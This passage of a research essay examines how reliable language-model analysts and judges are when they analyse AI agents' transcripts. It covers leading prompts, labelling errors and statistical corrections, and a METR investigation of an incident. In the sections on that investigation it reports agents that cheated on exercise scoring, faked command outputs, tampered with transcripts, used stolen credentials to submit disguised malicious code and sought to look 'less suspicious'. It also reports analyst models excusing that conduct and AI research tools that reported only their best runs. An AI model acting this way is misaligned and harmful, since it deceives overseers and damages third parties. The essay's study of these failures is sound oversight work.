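| A difference explained by response length | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, with a large sample | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 100% | 70% |

Balani and Panda write that the two combinations with rates of 97% and 100% account for nearly all the errors. But those two contain 59 of the 88 errors, and the combination at 70% contains another 21.

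Most of the responses counted in the 100% figure described the study as good evidence of no effect, when it was too small to show anything. They did not claim the positive effect that the instruction had asked for. Only 5 of all 480 responses presented a result as better than it was. The clearest sign of an analyst finding what the prompt asked for was unjustified criticism of a real effect. If a researcher tells a model to attack a finding, the resulting doubts are not independent evidence against it.

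Tone changed more often than substance. When the data showed no effect in a large sample, the instruction to look for support changed the tone of 90% of responses without making any of them wrong. The other tone figures are less informative because the judge often marked the same response as both "changed in tone only" and "changed in substance". Each kind of data had only one summary, so the 30 responses show how the model treats that summary, and the results may not apply to other datasets.

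### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the prompts asked for. Stating a belief had small effects in the experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues and by Bertran and colleagues, while telling the analyst to search for support had large ones. The statement "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices" falls between the two because it gives a goal without recommending any questionable method, but it was still enough to shift the results of several leading models.

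The studies also measured different things, which affects how large the effect appears. The cherry-picking prompt barely changed Claude Code's estimates but greatly changed its conclusions. Allen and Peterson's measure combines estimates and conclusions.

Whether better models are safer depends on the kind of influence. Hwang and colleagues found that the smallest judges were the least consistent, and *DeFrame* (2026), which studied social bias under positive and negative wordings, found that the gap between wordings generally shrinks in larger models. Allen and Peterson found the opposite for stated goals. These results are compatible, because larger models' greater skill with language helps them both to recognise that two questions are equivalent and to work out what the user hopes to hear. The pattern may not hold for all strong models, though, since Codex's verdicts hardly changed under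 a prompt that reversed most of Claude Code's.

### How genuine examples create false confidence

A biased selection of evidence can mislead a careful reader even when every item is genuine. Suppose a researcher thinks model B apologises in either 60% or 20% of its failed runs, and considers the two rates equally likely. An analyst finds three failed runs with apologies. If these were a random sample, each would be three times as likely under the higher rate, so the odds would become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1 in favour of 60%, a probability of about 96%. But if the analyst searched 200 failed runs for apologies, it would almost certainly have found three at either rate, so the odds should stay even.

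Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a general version of this. Someone has seen some data, *d*₀, and assigns each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). They choose one hypothesis, *h*\*, at random according to these probabilities, and tell it to a chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example, *d*₁, that it generates as if *h*\* were true. The person takes the example for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule:

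*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) / *p*(*d*₁ | *d*₀)

The denominator is the probability of seeing *d*₁, averaged over all the hypotheses the person considers possible. It is also how often the chatbot will produce *d*₁ across many such people, because their chosen hypotheses follow the same probabilities. In the average over all possible examples, the two therefore cancel:

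Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *d*₀) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

Both sums run over *d*₁. On average, people end up with the beliefs they started with, but each person who keeps receiving examples that fit the same hypothesis becomes increasingly certain of it. This can happen even if their only mistake is to treat the examples as a fair sample of the world, and they are neither biased nor gullible.

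Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence that obeyed the real rule. If someone guessed "increases by 2", the sequence 8-10-12 would fit both the guess and the real rule, while 2-8-14 would fit only the real rule and show that the guess was wrong.

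| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In the number puzzles, GPT-5.1 without special instructions had about the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. Random sequences led to five times as many discoveries. The size of that gap is uncertain because more people in the random-sequence group left before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed). Number puzzles are also very different from research on transcripts. But a researcher who asks an analyst for examples of a suspected pattern is in a similar position to these participants, and would learn more from relevant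 transcripts drawn at random.

### More hits and more false positives

Researchers have to tell a model analyst what to look for, but naming a pattern can make the model more likely to report it, whether or not it is there.

*Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) reports an example from SocSci-Repro-Bench, in which agents check whether published results can be reproduced. A prompt that encouraged confirmation raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible results from 62.1% to 74.1%, but its detection of results that could not be reproduced fell from 90% to 60%.

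Signal detection theory offers a way to tell whether such a prompt improves an analyst's judgement or only makes it say yes more often:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false positive rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If the prompt had only lowered the analyst's threshold for saying yes, *d*′ would have stayed the same. If we treat Vaughan's figures as hit and false positive rates, *d*′ fell from about 1.6 to 0.9. Codex approved more results and also became worse at telling good ones from bad.

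The encouraging prompt reduces precision more when the pattern is uncommon. Suppose an analyst with these rates searches 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain the pattern. With the neutral prompt, it reports about 62 real cases and 90 false ones, a precision of 41%. With the encouraging prompt, it reports 74 real cases and 360 false ones, a precision of 17%. That may be acceptable if people read every reported case, but the number of reports would be a very poor estimate of how common the pattern is.

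A researcher can define the behaviour in as much detail as necessary without revealing the expected result. For example, the judge's prompt needs to explain what counts as giving up, but it doesn't need to include the researcher's expectation that model B will do it more.

### Controls against a leading question

Allen and Peterson recommend running the same analysis with three requests: one neutral, one favouring the hypothesis and one opposing it. If the conclusions differ, something other than the evidence is affecting them. The check takes little effort and also works for single labels. A researcher can ask both "Did the agent deceive the user?" and "Was the agent honest with the user?", accept the label when the answers are consistent and read the transcript when they are not. But agreement is only a minimum requirement, because an analyst that misreads sarcasm will misread it however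 the question is phrased.

Hiding the hypothesis addresses the cause more directly. Researchers can replace the models' names with random codes, shuffle the transcripts and remove anything that reveals the expected answer, including earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a way to measure the effect of earlier scores by comparing judges that see only a response with judges that also see its earlier score. Allen and Peterson similarly removed everything that identified the model or the prompt before they used GPT-5.2 to extract results from the models' reports.

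Blinding is harder with transcripts than with tables. An agent may mention its own name or have a recognisable style, and a list of questions all about giving up reveals what the researcher is interested in. Adding questions about unrelated behaviours can disguise the hypothesis. Asking the analyst to guess the hypothesis afterwards would show whether this worked.

A decision rule fixed in advance limits how far the conclusion can stray from the results, but Claude Code's runs suggest that the analyst should not apply the rule itself. For example, a researcher could decide beforehand to report a difference only if model B gives up at least 10 percentage points more often and the confidence interval excludes zero, then use a few lines of code to produce the verdict from the labels. In fewer than 1% of Bertran and colleagues' runs, the analyst called a hypothesis supported when the estimate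 pointed the other way, or the reverse. The auditing model did not reliably notice these errors, so they used a program that compared the signs to correct them.

Rules and blinding don't help if a researcher reruns the analysis and keeps the version they like. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of runs, so someone who ran it seven times would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one supportive report (1 − 0.9⁷). According to Library Learning Space, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University found that two AI research tools sometimes did this on their own, running an experiment several times and reporting only the best outcome. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the full range of results from AI analyses, along with the exact prompts. For transcript analysis, this means reporting every question, every version of the judge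 and every run, including those that found nothing.

### An experiment on transcripts

To measure the effect on transcript analysis, researchers could build pairs of transcript collections. In some pairs both models would give up equally often, and in others one model would give up more often by a known amount. The researchers would assign each analyst at random to one of five prompts. One would ask a neutral question, two would state a belief that model A or model B gives up more often, and two would tell the analyst to find evidence for one of those beliefs. Random codes would replace the models' names so that an analyst could not rely on what it already knows about them.

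The researchers should record the analyst's label for each transcript, which transcripts it opened and quoted, and its final verdict. If the prompt's wording changed the labels, it would be affecting how the analyst reads the transcripts. If the labels stayed the same but the quoted transcripts became one-sided, the problem would be how the analyst selects transcripts. If only the verdict changed, having a program decide the verdict by a fixed rule would solve most of the problem.

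The pairs with equal rates would give the most important result: how much more often an analyst reports a nonexistent difference when the user expects one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in false reports from 10% to 20%, the researchers would need about 200 independent runs per prompt, spread over many different collections, so twenty would be too few. They should also test several models, including the strongest available, because the experiments on tables have given conflicting results about whether more capable models are easier to lead.

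## Do labelling errors change the conclusion, and can statistics repair it?

Some labels will be wrong even with a neutral question and a well-tested judge. When the behaviour is rare, a few wrong labels can matter, because missed cases and false alarms don't roughly cancel.

In the earlier example, agents cheated in 20 of 1,000 runs, and the judge flagged 67 runs, 18 of them correctly. The judge labelled 94.9% of the transcripts correctly, but its raw count gives a cheating rate of 6.7%, over three times the true rate of 2%.

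The share of transcripts that a judge flags is, on average,

*p* = *θ* × TPR + (1 − *θ*) × FPR

Here *θ* is the true rate of the behaviour, TPR is the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the judge catches, 90% in the example), and FPR is the false positive rate (5%). The same judge gives quite different results as *θ* changes:

| True rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Reported rate | Precision |
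|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 6.7% | 27% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 13.5% | 67% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 47.5% | 95% |
| 80% | 720 | 10 | 73.0% | 99% |

False positives and false negatives cancel only when the true rate is one third. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overestimates rates below the rate at which its errors cancel and underestimates those above it.

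### Differences that come from the judge

Comparisons between models are safer if the judge has the same error rates on both. The false alarms then largely cancel, and a real difference shrinks to 85% of its size (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, or 0.90 − 0.05). A small difference may be missed, but the errors will not produce a difference between models that behave the same.

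Suppose instead that model B writes longer explanations, which the judge more often mistakes for excuses, so the judge's false positive rate is 8% for B and 5% for A. Agents running on each model cheat in 20 of 1,000 runs. The judge flags 67 runs for A and about 96 for B, and a standard test gives a *p*-value of about 0.02. With 10,000 runs per model, the evidence for a difference would look overwhelming even though the cheating rates are the same, because more data makes the estimated flag rates more precise without correcting the judge's errors.

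*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that a comparison between groups is unbiased only if the labelling errors average zero in every group. Different language models make different errors, so a researcher who picks one as the judge also picks its pattern of errors, usually without knowing what that pattern is.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's errors reversed a comparison between two models on exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology, but the labels from the judge, Mistral Large, made Gemma appear 12.7 points less accurate, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them.

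Labelling errors can change the conclusion even when a model's agreement with human raters is good. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, averaged the scores that a panel of six language models gave to 860 essays by American students learning English. On a sample of 30 essays for each of four topics, the panel's agreement with trained raters was 0.66 on a version of kappa for rating scales, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". A test on the panel's scores found a significant difference in quality between topics (*p* = 0.0002), but the same test on the raters' scores did not (*p* = 0.47). The panel had overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06. Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that this can happen,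 but not how often.

In Arawjo's simulations, biased judges using rating scales produced false positives most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which counts as "almost perfect". This is probably because random errors hide a bias, so a significance test detects the bias more easily when the judge makes fewer of them. For yes-or-no labels, higher kappa did reduce the risk, but a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time.

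### How often wrong labels change a conclusion

The largest study of this problem comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label tweets, news articles and party manifestos. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets with 18 models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, using at least five plausible prompts for each task. The models produced 13 million labels.

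The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. When the two results disagreed, they counted the conclusion from the model's labels as wrong. They call it "LLM hacking" when a choice of model or prompt leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it.

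GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference for 26% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. That rate should be about 5%. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for the two kinds of hypothesis, which gives an overall risk of 31%. The smallest Llama model had a risk of 50%, hardly better than labels assigned at random (53%). Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimate of its size was off by 41% on average.

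These figures overstate the harm somewhat. The human labels are only a sample, and a change in the *p*-value from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, where the risk of a false positive approached 70%. But errors were still common far from the threshold, so borderline cases explain only part of the problem. The models are also all old. Larger models did better, although going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family cut the risk by only 5 percentage points.

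The researchers fitted a regression to all the combinations to learn what predicts a wrong conclusion, but it explained only 15% of the variation. Of the explained variation, 57% came from whether there was a significant difference in the first place, 21% from the task, 10% from the distance to the significance threshold, and 8% from how accurate the labels were. More accurate labels led to fewer wrong conclusions on average, but on one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

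Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk at all, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because the researchers had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Most tasks for which they could calculate agreement therefore had perfect agreement, which left little variation to correlate with the risk.

The style of the prompt, such as whether it included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. Yet someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by switching models and rewording prompts. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was none. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. These findings are compatible because changing the prompt can flip a given result even if no style of prompt is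 reliably better.

Each hypothesis was tested with at least 90 combinations of model and prompt, so luck alone would have produced some false positives if the results had been independent. But the combinations all labelled the same texts, so accurate labels would have given nearly the same answer each time. Even with only the seven best models, at least one combination still gave a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses. When a paper reports one model and one prompt, readers can't tell how many others the researcher tried.

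Baumann and colleagues then tested small sets of human labels. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave false positives about 10% of the time, while mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels gave them 30% to 38% of the time. Their headline claim that 100 human labels beat 100,000 from a model is based on these results. It applies only to false positives, which are easy to avoid when a sample is too small to detect much. Random labels also had a low false positive rate, 8%, but missed 93% of the real differences.

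### Working backwards from the judge's errors

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for *p* to recover the true rate:

*θ* = (*p* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the worked example, it gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.017/0.85 = 0.02, which is the true rate. The formula corrects only the rate, so the list of 67 flagged transcripts still contains 49 honest ones, with no indication of which they are.

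In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from human labels, and for rare behaviours a small mistake in those estimates changes the corrected rate a lot. If they put the false positive rate at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate is 3.1%. At 6% it is 0.8%, and at 7% it is negative. Measuring a false positive rate of 5% to within one percentage point would take human labels for about 1,800 honest runs.

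Lee and colleagues adapted the correction to language model judges and derived a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. Their formula also shows when the correction is worth using. If people label a random sample of transcripts from a large collection, they can use the labels to estimate the judge's error rates and correct its results, or they can ignore the judge and count the cheats in the sample. In the worked example, the corrected estimate has about 3.4 times the variance of the simple count, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

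The correction also needs a judge that flags real cases more often than false ones, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) spells out. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders, whose automatic check did not meet this condition. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. When a judge flags nothing, the correction formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. The check failed because nobody had connected the language model's assessments to it. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125.

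### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine the two kinds of label avoids error rates. Let *Y* be 1 if a person finds cheating in a transcript and 0 otherwise, and let *F* be 1 if the judge flags it. For every transcript, *Y* = *F* + (*Y* − *F*), so the same holds for averages over the whole collection:

average of *Y* = average of *F* + average of (*Y* − *F*)

The judge has labelled everything, so researchers know the first term exactly. They can estimate the second, the judge's average error, from a random sample that people have labelled:

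*θ̂* = *F̄*ₐₗₗ + (*Ȳ*ₛ − *F̄*ₛ)

The subscript *s* refers to the human sample. This estimator is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its average over possible samples equals the true value, however inaccurate the judge is.

Suppose people label 100 of the 1,000 transcripts and find two cheats, and the judge flagged seven of the same 100. The estimate is 6.7% + (2% − 7%) = 1.7%. If the judge had happened to flag four of the 100, the estimate would be 6.7% + (2% − 4%) = 4.7%. Using the human labels alone, the estimate is 2% in both cases.

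The estimate varies a lot from sample to sample because it depends on how many of the judge's errors are in the sample. The judge is wrong about 51 of the 1,000 transcripts, and only 20 contain cheating, so its errors add more noise than the cheating does. Plain PPI has about 2.5 times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone in this example, according to the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

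A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight:

*θ̂* = *Ȳ*ₛ + *λ*(*F̄*ₐₗₗ − *F̄*ₛ)

Setting *λ* = 0 gives the human count, and *λ* = 1 gives plain PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human ones, and here it is about 0.27. The two estimates become 2% + 0.27 × (6.7% − 7%) = 1.9% and 2% + 0.27 × (6.7% − 4%) = 2.7%, which are much closer together.

Arawjo gives a formula for what the judge adds. If people label *n* of *N* transcripts, and *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's labels and theirs, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from

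*n* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

human labels alone. In the worked example *ρ*² is about 0.23, so 100 human labels become worth about 126. A judge that is right 94.9% of the time thus saves its users 26 labels.

A version of PPI for rank-based tests removed the false finding when applied to the essays (*p* = 0.31). Arawjo repeated this with 300 random samples of human-scored essays. The corrected analysis would have led to a reported difference in 3.7% of them, the same rate as using the human scores alone. The uncorrected scores would always have led to a reported difference.

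Two 2026 papers extend the method. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* reports that GPT-5.2 matched only 68% of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and uses a classifier to pick out the comparisons where the model is likely to agree with people. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* covers rankings in which earlier results determine which models people compare next, which most previous versions of the method don't allow.

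### What each correction takes for granted

PPI needs human labels from a random sample of the collection under study. Researchers who study rare behaviours are often tempted to break this rule, because a random sample contains so few cases. Suppose they instead label 100 known cheats and 100 honest runs from an older project. The judge misses ten of the cheats and flags five of the honest runs, so it undercounts cheats by 2.5 percentage points in this set. PPI adds that to the raw 6.7% and reports 9.2%, which is further from the truth than the raw figure. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 2%, because it uses the judge's separate error rates on cheats and honest runs, which are the same as before even though cheating is far more common in the labelled set. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

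That advantage depends on the error rates staying the same. If the old cheats were blatant and the new ones are subtle, the judge will catch fewer than 90% of the new ones. The assumption is even riskier in comparisons between models. In the example with an 8% false positive rate for model B, correcting both models with A's error rates gives 2% for A and 5.5% for B. The false difference grows from 2.9 points to 3.5 because the formula divides it by 0.85.

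Fiedler shows how bad this can get with a weaker judge, Mistral Large. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
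| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate human labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Sharing the error rates made both comparisons worse than no correction. PPI++ did best, but even its interval missed the true difference on biology. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, along with the gap between the two. On biology, this figure was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, a gap large enough to be a clear reason not to share error rates. On mathematics, the gap was small enough to be chance, but sharing still failed, so a small gap does not prove that sharing is safe.

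Both corrections also assume that the human labels are correct. If annotators misjudge whether an agent broke a rule, the corrected rate will reflect their mistakes. Im's two annotators may well have made such mistakes on the policy questions where they often disagreed. As with validation, the sample must also exclude transcripts that researchers used to improve the judge. Arawjo warns that the correction will otherwise be too small.

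### Are the human labels enough on their own?

Any correction requires a random sample of human labels, which could be used on their own instead. The argument for PPI++ is that, with enough human labels, its estimate is at least as precise as one from those labels alone, whatever the quality of the judge. If the judge is useless, *λ*, the weight PPI++ gives to the judge's labels, goes to zero.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this guarantee fails for small samples. Researchers have to estimate *λ* from the same few labels, and the error in that estimate can outweigh what the judge contributes. For normally distributed data, the judge helps only if its correlation with the human labels exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.19 for 30 labels and 0.10 for 100. Many judges meet that threshold, but the usual confidence intervals are too narrow, which is more worrying. In an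 experiment on protein data with 20 labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In practice, they found smaller savings. The limit also applies to the worked example, because the judge is right 94.9% of the time, while the agents score 98% if an honest run counts as a correct answer.

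The experimental results vary with the task. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's votes between chatbot answers, and with the Rogan–Gladen correction none of them beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. But Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen when the human sample is random, so Lee and colleagues did not test the strongest method. In Arawjo's simulations, using PPI++ was equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels when *ρ*² was 0.4 and 2.3 times as many when it was 0.6, but the judge wasn't worth using when *ρ*² was below 0.2.

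Baumann and colleagues reached the most sceptical conclusion. They tested two related corrections, which reduced false positives but missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels did. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. But their design favoured human labels, because it included tasks where the human sample made up as much as 70% of the texts. In the smaller datasets, 1,000 labels were therefore most of the data that defined the right answer. By Arawjo's formula, when people have already labelled 70% of a collection, adding even a judge with a *ρ*² of 0.6 is equivalent to having only 1.2 times as many human labels.

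The dispute is therefore about how many human labels a judge saves. Neither side defends significance tests on raw judge labels. A correction is most likely to help when the behaviour is common, the judge is good, and the collection is many times larger than the human-labelled sample. For rare behaviours like the cheating in the worked example, the gain is small, and labelling 100 random transcripts by hand leaves a wide range of possible rates (about 0.2% to 7%) with or without a judge. Reading all 67 flagged transcripts may be more useful in that case. It would confirm the 18 real cases but would not find the two that the judge missed.

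### Testing the corrections on fully labelled transcripts

Most of this evidence comes from short texts, exam answers and simulations. Researchers could test the corrections on agents' transcripts by taking a few thousand transcripts, all labelled by people, and repeatedly drawing random samples of 30, 100 or 300 human labels, treating the rest as unknown. From each sample, they would estimate the true rate separately with the raw judge labels, the human labels alone, Rogan–Gladen and PPI++. For each method, they would record how wide the 95% intervals are and how often they contain the true rate. A correction that is as useful as doubling the number of human labels should make the intervals about 29% narrower, and they should contain the true rate just as often.

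The test should cover behaviours that occur in half of the runs and behaviours that occur in 1% of them, since the methods may well rank differently at the two rates. It should also include comparisons between models. Researchers could select transcripts from two models so that a behaviour is equally common in both, and any difference beyond chance would then come from the judge. If PPI++ with separate labels for each model rarely reported a difference in these transcripts, and detected planted differences more often than an analysis of the human labels alone, the case for using it on transcripts would be strong.

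Studies that validate a judge on a random sample already have the data to calculate *ρ*² and the judge's error rates for each model. Publishing these next to kappa would let readers work out how much the judge adds to the human labels, and whether its errors differ enough between models to explain the reported result.

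## Can people check an analysis of thousands of transcripts?

Every remedy for a model analyst's errors needs people at some point, whether to label a random sample, follow up an NLA's leads, or check that the transcripts in a null comparison lack the pattern. METR's report of August 2026 describes how well human checking works when the analyst has read far more than any person could. Its three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed many of their analysts' mistakes.

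The incident began in July, when OpenAI gave hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and used it mostly to look for ways to cheat, often because their exercises were impossible. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal it.

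### A thousand pages about 1,300 transcripts

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Albergotti (2026) estimates in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the transcripts alone were as long as 10,000 novels. At 90,000 words per novel, each transcript would take about 46 hours to read. Three people working twelve hours a day for six days could have read fewer than five transcripts in full. Albergotti's estimate is probably low, since METR describes many transcripts as several million tokens long.

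The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large trees of further agents. OpenAI supplied the credits for this free of charge. They were worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. Much of the work consisted of twelve sweeps. In each, GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and listed relevant passages, explaining them and rating their importance. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, looked up some of the surrounding text, and wrote a report.

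The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis of the full set of transcripts, and they were short of time even for the summaries.

The agents didn't have an overview either. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research investigator who did most of the transcript analysis, says that a single analysis agent could read only a tiny part of the data, and that agents may have had trouble getting useful work out of the agents below them. The account of the whole incident therefore came from summaries of summaries, and people read selected passages.

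### How the errors came to light

The errors METR discloses include the invented differences between two sets of transcripts and an early draft of a figure that left out a large amount of data. The investigators did not notice the missing data for some time, and they don't explain how they discovered either error. A figure with missing data can look normal to someone who doesn't know how much data it should contain.

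Some results were easier to question because they conflicted with other records. To sort messages by purpose, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the most important messages that each agent read or wrote. This produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, far more than the message board contained. METR suspects that many of the extras were messages that agents had tried and failed to post. A search for agents that had faked the recorded output of their commands also found an apparent case dated before the main message board existed. METR now thinks that either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the agent had not faked anything.

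A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work. When the investigators grouped these into broader categories, they found that Terra was very unreliable at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the program that scored the exercises. They sensibly merged the two categories. But Terra may have mixed up other categories too, because the investigators ran the analysis at the last minute and did not inspect what context it received with each message. METR's graphs of what the agents were working on depend on these labels.

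The first sweep for deception also missed the faked outputs, which the investigators discovered only through follow-up work on their third visit. They then added a sweep for tampering, and further analysis of its results found 96 transcripts with faked outputs, about 7% of the total. This still missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The investigators knew of these misses only because they had found the cases another way, so the true number is probably higher than 96.

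False alarms were easier to deal with when there were few of them. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten passages, and METR counts between three and six of them as real. METR concludes that agents very rarely thought of alerting anyone. This depends on how many cases the sweep missed, and METR reports no estimate of that. With about 1,300 transcripts, though, the sweep would have to have missed many cases for the conclusion to be wrong.

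Another count depended on how broadly the investigators defined the behaviour. A sweep found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scoring. METR thinks the 20% figure is too low because the model interpreted the question narrowly.

### Analysts that took the agent's side

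METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In the clearest example, the agent under study had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, and had labelled it as temporary diagnostics. An analysis agent described the submission without making clear that it was deceptive.

The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, and its answer was worse. It suggested that the first account might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission and the project's owner might have approved it too, as far as the agent knew. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved the job. A reader who doubted the first account and relied on this second opinion would have become less suspicious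 of conduct that deserved suspicion.

The transcripts may have contributed to this, because they included the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and the agents described their work in terms of teams, owners, authorisations and vetoes. A summary that repeats those words can make an attack sound like an ordinary, approved project. GPT-5.6 Sol was also reading the work of closely related models, so the bias might be related to the self-preference of some judges, but the investigation did not test this.

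It is sometimes unclear whether a charitable reading is wrong. One agent considered disguising part of its code so that it would look "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued that this was not especially concerning because the first agent had an automated filter in mind, not a person. That could be true, but a reader who has seen only the quoted sentence can't tell.

METR worries that its analysts made the agents' reasoning and deception look more innocent than they were, and their coordination more impressive. One of its main findings, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to avoid detection by humans, came from sweeps and summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol. The suspected bias would make this motivation look rarer than it was. OpenAI's own monitoring, which was still under way, had found nothing notable either. METR accepts that its sweeps could have missed much stronger examples, especially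 if there were only a few.

### Why spot checks were hard

Readers often could not check a claim in this investigation just by opening the cited passage, because the passage made little sense by itself. The first message on the main board contained the words "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". To understand it, a reader had to know that the agent had been told to exploit a particular bug, and that the program discarded the output of the faulty code, which made the exercise impossible. The investigators themselves first took "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, for a stage of a large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

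The analysts' reports were also long, hard to follow and often left out the most important findings. Greenblatt says the investigators checked the most important claims by hand and tried to make the analysts present their evidence clearly enough for a person to judge. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but it does not reveal what the reports left out. The investigators did not learn about the faked outputs, or about an agent that had directed much of the cheating, until their third visit.

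Random spot checks would also have left a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a thousand pages contain 10,000 factual claims, and people check 60 of them at random and find no errors. The error rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%, or 500 false claims. If each check took an hour because it required so much context, those 60 checks would use more than a quarter of the time three people have in six twelve-hour days.

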